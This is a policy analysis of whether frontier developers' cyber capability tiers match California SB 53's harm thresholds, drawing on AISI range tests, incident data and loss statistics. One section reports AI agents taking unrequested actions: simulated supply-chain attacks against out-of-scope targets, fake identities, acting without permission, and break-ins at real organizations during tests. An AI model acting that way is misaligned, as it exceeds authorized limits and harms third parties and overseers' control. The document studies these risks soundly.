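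The mismatch can leave very serious attacks outside the cyber clause. If a gang steered a High model through a break-in that caused $300 billion in damage, the harm would be severe by OpenAI's definition, but the clause might not cover it.

### One incident or many

The High level is largely about the quantity of attacks. OpenAI says it is concerned that a High model could upset the balance between attackers and defenders by "significantly automating and scaling the volume of existing cyberattacks". Such an increase could do enormous damage without a single large incident. If attackers used a model to carry out 100,000 extra break-ins, each costing the victim $2 million, the total would be $200 billion. But each break-in would cost only 0.2% of the $1 billion that SB 53 requires from one incident, so none would meet the definition unless the break-ins were connected closely enough to count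 as one incident.

OpenAI's definition of severe harm does not require the harm to come from a single incident. But to track a danger with formal levels, OpenAI requires that the harm be felt immediately once it occurs, or be inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. A wave of separate attacks over several months fits that criterion less well than one attack on a power grid, since defenders could respond between attacks. OpenAI still tracks cyber capabilities and gives attack volume as its main reason for the High level.

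OpenAI's Critical level is closer to the legal definition here too. A single new attack on an industrial system could exceed either of SB 53's thresholds, and OpenAI considers new methods especially dangerous because defenders cannot predict them. A Critical model could also increase the number of ordinary attacks, so the designation does not indicate which outcome is more likely.

Google's phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" can be read in two ways. Expected harm is normally the probability of each possible event multiplied by its damage, then added up. On that reading, 1,000 extra attacks costing $1 million each and a 10% chance of one attack costing $10 billion both add $1 billion of expected harm, but only the $10 billion attack could meet the law's single-incident condition. The phrase could also mean a higher chance of attacks that are each severe. This second reading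 is closer to SB 53, and Google's reference to "high impact cyber attacks" supports it, but the framework's wording is not conclusive.

### What the model is compared with

A claim that a model makes attacks easier depends on what attackers could do without it. OpenAI tracks a danger only if the harm would be "net new", meaning that the same kind of attacker could not cause it at the same scale and cost using existing tools without frontier AI. Its framework gives the tools of 2021 as an example. The definition of its High level refers only to "existing bottlenecks", without a date. Google compares its models with a world that has no generative AI.

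SB 53 has no baseline of this kind for attacks. The model must "materially contribute" to the harm, but the law does not expressly require that the harm would have been impossible, or even less likely, without the model. The exclusion for publicly accessible information involves a comparison with other sources, but it is of little relevance to attacks.

The choice of baseline can greatly change how much uplift a model appears to give. Suppose an attack would have cost a gang $1 million to prepare in 2021 and costs $200,000 with the tools now on sale, including other companies' models. A new model lowers the cost to $150,000, which is 85% less than in 2021 and 25% less than with today's alternatives. A developer could use the first figure to argue that its model gives attackers major uplift, or the second to argue that it adds rather little.

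A fixed baseline also becomes outdated. As attackers adopt ordinary AI tools, the gap between any new model and the tools of 2021 will keep growing, even if the model is no better than its competitors. An old baseline is therefore useful for tracking how much AI as a whole has changed cyberattacks, but less useful for deciding how much one developer's latest release contributes to a particular incident, which is closer to what SB 53's wording requires.

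### Ability and risk

The Preparedness Framework lists abilities and risks in separate columns of the same table. For the High level, OpenAI writes that removing the bottlenecks "may upset" the balance between attack and defense. For Critical, it writes that the ability "could lead to catastrophe". These entries give reasons to worry about a model that reaches each level, but they don't estimate how probable the harm is. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI assesses the likelihood of severe harm in actual use separately, using threat models that take safeguards into account.

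Google's level comes closer to describing a risk, because its definition includes expected harm. But Google states that its critical capability levels (CCLs) mark the point at which a model may pose a heightened risk "absent mitigation measures". Under its framework, Google aims to inform government authorities about a model at a CCL if the model also poses "an unmitigated and material risk" to the public. That extra condition would be unnecessary if every model at a CCL posed such a risk.

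Moving from a developer's capability level to a legal finding therefore requires a probability, or at least a judgment about one, for harm of the size and kind that the law covers. OpenAI has written a document that should include this step.

### OpenAI's one set of tiers for two sizes of harm

The Frontier Governance Framework is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53. In announcing it, OpenAI wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, and that the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties. For example, OpenAI carried the cyber tiers over directly from the Preparedness Framework.

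Tier 3 repeats both conditions for Critical almost word for word. Tier 2 repeats the description of High and adds that the model gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". This makes the focus on human attackers more explicit, so Tier 2 matches SB 53's cyber clause slightly less closely than High does. Tier 1 has no counterpart among the Preparedness Framework's two levels. It covers models whose help is equivalent to public resources and models that "may provide material technical assistance to active cyber operations" using known methods.

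OpenAI left the dangerous abilities described in its tiers nearly unchanged but lowered its threshold for "severe harm." In the Preparedness Framework, the term means thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the Frontier Governance Framework, it includes more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident, which lowers the financial threshold by a factor of at least 100.

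The dates help explain the wording of the tiers. OpenAI published the current High and Critical definitions on April 15, 2025, more than five months before Newsom signed SB 53, so it cannot have fitted them to the enacted law. But OpenAI still needs a reason to think the tiers suit the smaller scale.

One possible reason is that both kinds of harm require the same ability. An attacker who can break into a widely used product may have little control over whether the damage stops at $1 billion or reaches $200 billion, because much depends on how many organizations use the product and how quickly they can repair it. If the largest cyberattacks usually work this way, a single threshold could cover both kinds of harm.

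This argument is weakest at Tier 1. OpenAI's examples for that tier include "coordinated campaigns affecting multiple organizations" and advice that helps a campaign last longer. An attacker with such help might well cause more than $1 billion in damage without any Tier 2 capability. The NotPetya malware caused billions of dollars in damage in 2017, before frontier models existed. SB 53's cyber clause would still exclude many of these attacks because people would be directing them. But that exclusion depends on who acts, so it does not show that the threshold for Tier 2 matches the $1 billion threshold.

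OpenAI could also argue that the tiers only signal when staff should look more closely, and that staff judge the risk afterward. The framework partly supports this interpretation. OpenAI writes that it estimates "the severity and probability of harm" for cyber offense, that its tier system incorporates risk estimates, and that it considers the scale and probability of harm when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It also adds safety margins.

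If those estimates use the legal numbers, it matters less that the tiers came from a document about larger harm. But then the estimates, not the tiers, connect a model to catastrophic risk. The framework gives no probability or expected damage for any cyber tier, so a reader cannot check whether OpenAI made its estimates for a $1 billion incident or a $200 billion one. Safety margins do not solve this problem, because they protect against underestimating what a model can do, not against uncertainty about how much damage a correctly measured ability could cause. A model may also become able to cause the smaller harm before it reaches a threshold set for the larger one.

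OpenAI could better justify the boundary between Tier 1 and Tier 2 by explaining why even the most capable Tier 1 model is unlikely to contribute materially to a billion-dollar incident of the kind SB 53 covers, and what changes at Tier 2. It might find that the existing boundary is sound, or that it needs another tier below the present Tier 2 or a separate threshold for models that can act alone.

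OpenAI splits SB 53's clause on unsupervised conduct between two categories. The Frontier Governance Framework places murder, assault, extortion and theft by an autonomous model under "loss of control" and leaves cyberattacks under "cyber offense", which mostly concerns enabling attacks. The loss-of-control tiers measure autonomy, deception and the ability to avoid detection, and OpenAI calls most of them exploratory. A model in cyber Tier 2 that was also very good at evading monitoring would be more worrying under the statute than its cyber tier alone suggests, but OpenAI has no combined tier for such a model.

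The copied wording could also stop matching the original. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, and the company has promised to assess it at least once every 12 months. The rewrite of the Preparedness Framework that Constantin reported in August 2026 would not by itself change the SB 53 tiers. Until OpenAI updated both documents, a model could meet a new definition of Critical without reaching Tier 3, or reach Tier 3 without meeting the new definition.

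### Anthropic's and Google's documents

Anthropic also keeps its legal compliance document separate from its voluntary one. It published a Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, and was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; AI sabotage; and loss of control. Anthropic describes a "tiered system for evaluating model capabilities" in these areas, so it too starts with capabilities and has to reason from them to the harm the law defines.

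Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, remains in force as a statement of what the company considers best practice, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. Keeping separate documents lets a developer write legal tiers to suit the statute and use its own levels for other purposes. But a large developer's duty to comply with its SB 53 framework probably does not extend to every promise in a separate voluntary policy, so a reader who sees that an Anthropic or OpenAI model has reached some level needs to know which document the level comes from.

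A member of GovAI, which researches AI governance, observed in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that Google does not appear to have published a separate compliance framework, and tentatively welcomed this, considering other companies' separate frameworks unnecessary. If Google does use a single document, its capability levels cannot conflict with a second set written for regulators.

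Google's framework barely addresses SB 53, the law it apparently serves. Its only reference to the law is a footnote link to Anthropic's announcement of its own compliance framework. Google does not use the term "catastrophic risk" or the law's numbers. The GovAI reviewer criticized Google for not explaining the line between significant and severe harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That criticism applies even more strongly to cyberattacks, where Google has one level and an undefined scale. OpenAI states the legal figures beside its tiers, so readers can see that the two do not obviously match.

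## From test results to attacks on defended systems

In the formula for expected incidents, p is the chance that a serious attempt succeeds. It depends on the target as well as the model, but a capability level describes only the model. Real companies may have staff who watch for intruders, which makes an attack harder than most tests, but they may also have forgotten servers and careless users, which can make it easier.

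### What each kind of test leaves out

| Test | What a success shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag challenge | The model can do a particular task in a practice system | Linking many tasks together, choosing a target, avoiding detection |
| Exploit benchmark | The model can turn a flaw in real software into a working exploit | Finding a victim that runs the software, reaching it, using the access afterward |
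| Cyber range | The model can carry a long attack across several machines | Usually defenders, real users and the disorder of a large network |
| Human uplift trial | People do better at set tasks with the model than without it | Real targets, months of practice, fear of arrest |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research organization that tests frontier models. It used to adapt public capture-the-flag challenges but later began building its own cyber ranges. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) wrote that AISI switched because the challenges were unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing defenders' monitoring.

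In a test without monitoring, a model can try hundreds of passwords or scan every machine without lowering its score. On a monitored network, the same behavior might alert someone within minutes. A test without monitoring therefore can't distinguish a model that breaks in quietly from one that a security team would have stopped at the first step.

A test also gives the model a clear objective, so the model can skip some of the work an attacker has to do. A criminal who wants a ransom has to work out which machines the victim cannot do without, whether the victim has backups and how much it might pay. A model that reliably reaches a stated goal may be much worse at making these judgments.

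Contamination from training data is a serious problem for claims that a model can discover zero-days. It matters less for claims about attacks on companies that have not installed old security updates, because a model that has only memorized a published flaw can still use it against them.

Human uplift trials come closest to measuring how much a model helps an attacker, but they are expensive, so they tend to be small. With 30 people in each group, a trial would have a less than 50% chance of detecting a true doubling of the success rate, from 20% to 40%, at the usual standard of statistical significance. A trial that finds "no significant uplift" may therefore have missed a large effect.

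### How tests can understate a model

Other errors make models look weaker than they are. Testers usually limit how many tokens, the units of text that models read and write, a model can use on each task. The most common of these errors is setting that limit too low.

For one series of tests, AISI sets the token limit at 2.5 million so that it can compare models over time. It estimates each model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for a task that the model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts the horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, at 16 minutes. AISI acknowledges that the limit understates what models can do. GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks within the limit, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit.

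AISI runs these tests with simple software around the model, and better tools would probably raise the scores. An attacker could also help a model when it gets stuck, which testers normally do not do. A later version of a model may also do considerably better under the same name.

These errors do not cancel out the omissions in the table. A larger budget may show that a model can finish a longer attack, but it does not show whether a security team would catch the attack.

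### The 32-step range

Models have improved quickly on AISI's simpler tests. Their success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was succeeding at 73% of expert-level tasks.

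To test models on longer attacks, AISI built The Last Ones, a range that simulates a small corporate network. The model has to steal sensitive data from a protected database, which takes 32 steps, including exploring the network, stealing login details, moving between machines and reverse engineering software. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones and describes budgets of up to 100 million tokens.

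AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all 10 attempts, so the seven unfinished attempts averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be due to chance.

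The new version also solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. No model had solved it before. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck on the range's ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial equipment, so AISI could not tell how well it could attack that equipment.

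Small improvements at each step can greatly increase how often a model completes a long attack. In a simplified case where all 32 steps are independent and equally hard, a model that completes each step with probability q completes the whole attack with probability q³². It would finish 3 attempts in 10 if q were about 96.3%, and 6 in 10 if q were about 98.4%, so a gain of about two percentage points per step would double the number of complete attacks.

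Longer attacks also give defenders more chances to intervene. If defenders have a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each step, only 0.95³² ≈ 19% of attacks get through all 32 steps. A model that would complete 60% of attacks on an undefended network would then complete about 12%. At 1% per step, it would complete about 43%.

The Last Ones cannot show which figure is more realistic. AISI said its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tools and did not penalize actions that would trigger security alerts. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks that an attacker had already entered. It could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

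### A hardened network without defenders

On December 1, 2026, AISI published results for a much harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the designers did not plant a route to the goal, unlike in The Last Ones. AISI built the range with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security.

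The network had separate corporate, management and research sections. Its protections included encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and endpoint protection software, which looks for malicious activity on each machine. The model had to gain administrative control of the research section, starting without any login details for the company's accounts.

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor OpenAI released in mid-November. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut a twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

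GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The 2.5-million-token limit in AISI's time-horizon tests would have stopped that run after about 3% of its tokens. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

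Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this range is at least 78%. But all the runs were against one network, and more runs on that network would not show how the model would do against a different one.

The technical report behind these results, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), covers models with their cyber safeguards disabled. Several other features of the test probably made the attack easier:

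- The company had no security team, and no human or AI responded to the intrusion.
- AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections, including one for stored login details, because they worked poorly on the simulated machines.
- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onward.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal systems that they should first have had to break into.

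Other features may have made the test harder than a real attack. The range had no real users to deceive and none of the old, half-forgotten systems that give intruders a way into many companies. The NCSC said the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This fairly describes what the models can do with enough time and money. But the findings do not set a minimum value of p for a company with a security team, because the team might stop an attack that would have succeeded in the range.

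Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organization, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of UK company networks on their own, Help Net Security reported. That judgment relies partly on the NCSC's knowledge of how poorly many organizations protect themselves, which tests of a model can't measure.

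Astra did less well on FrontierCyber, a benchmark from Irregular, one of OpenAI's outside testers. The benchmark's challenges may require a model to find a new flaw or exploit a known one in a realistic setup. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at the easy, medium and hard levels and found zero-days in widely used software. But most medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any at the highest level, Elite. Astra's perfect record on Zero Energy therefore does not mean that it can defeat any well-protected target.

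AISI plans to strengthen the separation between parts of the Zero Energy network and to test models from inside and outside the network. Testing models on a range where people actively respond to the attack would reduce the uncertainty about p more than these changes would.

### Which stages of an attack become cheaper

A model may also add to cyber risk without completing an attack alone, by greatly reducing the effort or money that human attackers need for one demanding stage. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's method for measuring this.

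The researchers used more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, and data on other incidents, to choose seven common types of attack, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks. They looked for bottlenecks, the stages where attackers need the most time, money or skill, using records of past break-ins and expert cost estimates, as in the Gemini 3 Pro threat model.

Next, they chose tests that matched the bottlenecks. Ideally, each test would show how much time a model saves, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user still needs and how easily it can repeat the task against other targets. The researchers compare this to how economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods. Google would track the cost of a basket of attacks as models improve.

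The researchers tried the method on an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 private challenges. It succeeded 40% of the time on operational security, which includes avoiding detection, but only 6.25% on exploiting flaws. The researchers suggested that the operational security challenges were easier partly because they required fewer long sequences of exact commands. They concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and that AI at the time mainly increased the speed and scale of attacks.

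The method is better suited to estimating risk than a single test score, because it starts with what holds real attackers back. But the trial measured only success rates, and a 40% success rate does not show how much money an attacker would save, especially if someone has to check the other 60% of the model's work. The trial also allowed only 30 commands per challenge, so it may have understated what the model could do with more time.

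Google has continued to use the method. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 1 of 12 hard challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro later solved 11 of 12 in what appears to be the same set. That is rapid progress on the test, but it does not validate the method. To validate it, Google would have to predict which attacks would become cheaper or more common and then compare the predictions with real attacks. The Gemini 3 Pro report contains no such comparison.

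NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) offers some indirect support for the findings of Rodriguez and colleagues, although it does not test their cost estimates. The agency considers AI "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attackers but unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. The $168 median cost of breaking into Zero Energy is the kind of figure the method needs, but calculating how much AI saves would also require knowing what it costs to have skilled people attack the same network.

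### Break-ins at real organizations

Incidents outside the laboratory avoid many problems of simulation because the targets are real. OpenAI says its safeguards for Astra must deal with both malicious people using the model and the model taking unauthorized actions. There is now field evidence of both dangers, though from different models.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case of deliberate misuse. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic linked the group to the Chinese state. The attackers broke into a small number of the organizations and stole data. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work,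 with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

This case is unusually useful because Anthropic reported the approximate number of targets as well as the successes. Most of the attempts failed, even though a skilled group was behind them. But the model is now old, and Anthropic could report only on the campaign it caught. It is also doubtful that the campaign would meet SB 53's condition of no meaningful human oversight, because the attackers played a role in it.

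Evidence about unauthorized actions comes from both simulations and real incidents. On September 28, 2026, AISI reported that a pre-release version of Astra had carried out unrequested supply-chain attacks in simulations. Such attacks reach victims through software they get from someone else. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards off, Astra completed one against targets outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

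In independent tests that OpenAI included in Astra's system card, the model also created fake identities and sometimes went ahead without permission after asking for it. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes these results. The results show that Astra may exceed its instructions, but not how often it would deceive real people.

Models have also reached real systems during tests. About 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face from July 11 to 13, 2026. OpenAI did not discover until July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

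Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during tests with faulty settings. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

AISI also had trouble with its own tests. It later explained that it had been comparing two ranges in an exercise with seven models and 122 runs. The agents had live internet access to download tools. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol took two unauthorized actions while looking for a way into the simulated network. AISI had named several systems as off limits but had not explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet, and it thinks this omission may have contributed to the incident.

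The Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents together establish that AI models can break into real organizations without anyone telling them to. This is stronger evidence than any cyber range can provide, and it is directly relevant to SB 53's clause on unsupervised cyberattacks. But the agents were already trying to complete hacking tests, in some cases with safeguards off, so the incidents are much weaker evidence about whether a model doing office work would start attacking unrelated organizations.

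They also don't show how often such attacks succeed. People investigate successful break-ins more thoroughly than failed ones, and some successful ones may never be discovered. Without the number of attempts, nobody can calculate p from a list of victims.

Separate AI-assisted attacks have also recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department, according to The Jakarta Post. The UK attack left some of the Department for Work and Pensions' online services down for days, Engadget reported. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reported that the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. That may reflect more attacks, better detection of AI's role or both. The increase is evidence more about N, the number of serious attempts, than about how likely each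 is to succeed.

None of these accounts describes statutory-scale harm, but there are too few incidents to rule it out. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into four organizations by the end of July. Even if these were a random sample of such break-ins, the absence of statutory-scale harm in all four would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a chance of up to 53% that the next one would cause it. The true chance is probably far lower, but the evidence for that has to come from the much longer record of ordinary cyberattacks.

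### Defenders can use the same models

A model that finds flaws for attackers can also find them for defenders to fix. Defenders have some advantages, since they can inspect their own source code and systems without having to hide, and software makers can test a product before releasing it.

AISI found an example in a cloud computing system, where a mistake in the settings let an ordinary user reach other people's data by combining five steps. A frontier model found the mistake for less than £150 in tokens, and AISI thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Cheap searches like this could let defenders fix many weaknesses that attackers now rely on.

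Developers are trying to give defenders a head start. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Skeptics argued that Anthropic was exaggerating the danger, partly because GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. If they are right, Mythos added less risk than Anthropic claimed, and giving it to defenders first also helped them less.

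The main objection to relying on defenders is that after a flaw is found, someone still has to write an update, check that it does not break anything and install it on every affected machine. Suppose attackers need 20 days to exploit a newly published flaw and a company installs the update after 30, leaving it exposed for 10 days. If a model cuts the attackers' time to 1 day, the company is exposed for 29 days, and it would have to install the update by day 11 to bring that back to 10.

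Haigh therefore advised organizations to fix flaws in internet-facing systems within hours, not days. A company that updates its software automatically may be able to do that, but a hospital or factory whose machines cannot stop for every update is much less likely to. Some old systems cannot receive updates at all, and the NCSC recommends taking them offline or replacing them. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that "tech on the cheap" has left UK organizations with longstanding weaknesses that AI can find and exploit.

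Monitoring could help while organizations catch up. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reported Haigh as saying that attacks by the newest models would be detectable, but that detection would help only if defenders reacted in time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so a security team that checked its alerts only the next morning could have been too late.

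Better defenses could lower the average p across all companies while leaving it high for those that are slow to change. SB 53's definition requires only one sufficiently large incident, so besides the average, a developer has to consider how much damage an attacker could do through the organizations that remain easy to break into.

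## From a successful attack to fifty casualties or a billion dollars

GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on the Zero Energy range ended when the model gained administrative control of the simulated company's research section. An intruder with that much control of a real company could copy some files and leave, or wipe every machine and stop the business for a month. Both would count as successes in p, the chance that a serious attempt succeeds. The difference between them matters only for t, the tail probability, which is the chance that a successful attack causes harm above SB 53's thresholds.

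### Why some attacks cost so much

The cost of a disruptive attack depends largely on three quantities:

loss ≈ organizations disrupted × loss per organization per day × days of disruption

A company that loses $10 million a day would have to be offline for 100 days to lose $1 billion. A thousand companies that each lose $100,000 a day would reach the same total in ten days. An attack on one ordinary company is therefore unlikely to come near the $1 billion legal threshold unless the malware spreads or many other companies depend on the victim.

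In June 2017, the Russian military released the NotPetya malware through a Ukrainian software firm, and it then copied itself from machine to machine. The security company ESET estimated that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine, but the Danish shipping company Maersk still lost $300 million, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). Attackers who target one country may have little control over the total cost of the attack.

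The February 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare caused wide disruption without spreading from company to company. Change processes insurance claims for a large share of American health care providers, so when it went offline, hospitals and pharmacies whose own computers still worked could not get paid. UnitedHealth Group, which owns Change, told investors that the attack cost it about $3 billion that year.

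The cost of the cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover depended heavily on how long recovery took. The company stopped production at its UK factories for five weeks from September 1, 2025, and the attack affected about 5,000 businesses, according to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*. ITPro's *Former NCSC head says the Jaguar Land Rover attack* reported that the Cyber Monitoring Centre, which grades major cyberattacks, estimated the cost to the UK at £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, most likely £1.9 billion, not counting any ransom.

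Spread evenly over the five weeks, £1.9 billion is about £54 million a day. At that rate, the losses would have passed $1 billion after about two weeks. If the company had restarted its factories in ten days, the losses from the same break-in might have stayed below SB 53's figure.

### How certain the totals are

Damage estimates for the same attack can differ by a factor of eight. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* puts the damage from NotPetya at about $10 billion, while Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian military intelligence agency (GRU)-connected hackers launch NotPetya malware attack* gives $1.2 billion. The lower figure is hard to believe as a global total, because the drug company Merck and the delivery company FedEx together reported losses of about $1.3 billion.

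WannaCry, another self-spreading attack from 2017, was either on the edge of SB 53's threshold or far above it, depending on the estimate. GovAI estimates that it caused about $1 billion in damage, while Security Boulevard's *London Calling* (2024) puts the cost of recovery at $4 billion to $8 billion.

Published totals may also include items that a court would not count as property damage. The Jaguar Land Rover figure covers business interruption, incident response, rebuilding computer systems and interruption to suppliers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*. That figure is about $2.5 billion, so the attack would meet the $1 billion threshold only if at least 40% of the total counted as property damage.

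If all four attacks count, the average rate over the nine years from 2017 to 2025 was about 0.44 a year. If such attacks happen independently and at a steady rate, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 0.12 to 1.1 a year. These are only the best-known cases, so a complete count could be higher.

To turn this rate into t, one has to divide the number of very costly attacks by the number of successful attacks, and the result depends on what counts as an attack. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FBI received 859,532 cybercrime complaints in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. That is about $19,000 per complaint. If every complaint counts as an attack, perhaps one in a million reaches $1 billion. If only break-ins at large companies count, the share could be thousands of times higher. A developer therefore has to use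 the same definition of an attack for N, p and t.

### Deaths during hospital attacks

The best evidence on casualties comes from ransomware attacks on US hospitals. *Hacked to Pieces*, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, links 74 attacks that affected 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021 to records from Medicare, the federal insurance program that mainly covers people over 65.

The researchers measured how much more often patients at attacked hospitals died if they were there when the attack began than if they had left during the previous five weeks. Because patients in the hospital on a given day tend to be sicker than those who have already gone home, the researchers made the same comparison at hospitals elsewhere in the state that had not been attacked. They estimated the attack's effect as the difference between the two results.

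In-hospital mortality rose by 0.77 percentage points, a relative increase of about 21%. The p-value was 0.07, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. With hospitals that were attacked later as the comparison group instead, the increase was 1.2 points, or 36%. In the 31 most severe attacks, where hospitals diverted ambulances or delayed scheduled care, the increase was between 1.28 and 1.87 points.

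The abstract of the published version gives a relative increase in deaths of 34% to 38%, as reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). The working paper reports no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Some attacks may have hastened the deaths of patients who would have died within weeks anyway, or the 30-day figures may have been too noisy to show an effect.

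The average number of deaths per attack is small compared with SB 53's threshold. Ransomware attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients over the six years, or less than one per attack, according to SecureWorld (2024). At 0.26 to 0.41 deaths per hospital, a single attack would have to hit roughly 125 to 200 hospitals to kill 51 Medicare patients. The largest attack in the study affected 22 hospitals.

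Fewer hospitals might be enough, because the study covers only patients in traditional Medicare and does not count serious injuries, which SB 53 treats the same as deaths. If deaths among other patients doubled the toll, 60 to 100 hospitals would suffice.

Nearby hospitals took in most of the patients that the attacked hospitals could not treat, and the researchers found no increase in deaths at the nearby hospitals. If an attack disabled every hospital in a region, patients would have no nearby hospital to go to, so deaths could rise faster than the number of hospitals affected. The most likely way to reach so many hospitals at once is through shared software or a shared supplier, as in the Change Healthcare attack.

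Harm may also continue after the computers are working again. Krebs on Security (2019) described a Vanderbilt University study of more than 3,000 hospitals, about 10% of which had experienced a data breach. After a breach, patients with suspected heart attacks waited an extra 2.7 minutes for an electrocardiogram, and there were as many as 36 more deaths per 10,000 heart attacks a year. The researchers linked the delays to work done to fix the breach. But data breaches include lost laptops and improper access to records as well as hacking, so the study is weaker evidence about cyberattacks than the ransomware research.

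Even if none of the 74 attacks harmed more than 50 people, the next one could still have up to a 4% chance of doing so, at 95% confidence.

An attack on the power grid could put far more people in danger, but there are even fewer past cases to learn from. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* summarizes a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe on catastrophic attacks on the US grid. He considered an attack that would black out around 100 million people for roughly a week, which is four orders of magnitude more disruptive than any recorded cyberattack on a grid. A far smaller blackout could meet SB 53's threshold if it killed or seriously injured enough people.

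### Why a few large losses say little about the next one

Cyber losses are heavy-tailed, which means that very large losses are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. More exactly, *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (2022) describes a heavy-tailed distribution as one whose tail is heavier than an exponential distribution's. A common example is the power law. For losses above some minimum x₀,

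P(loss ≥ x) = (x₀ / x)^α

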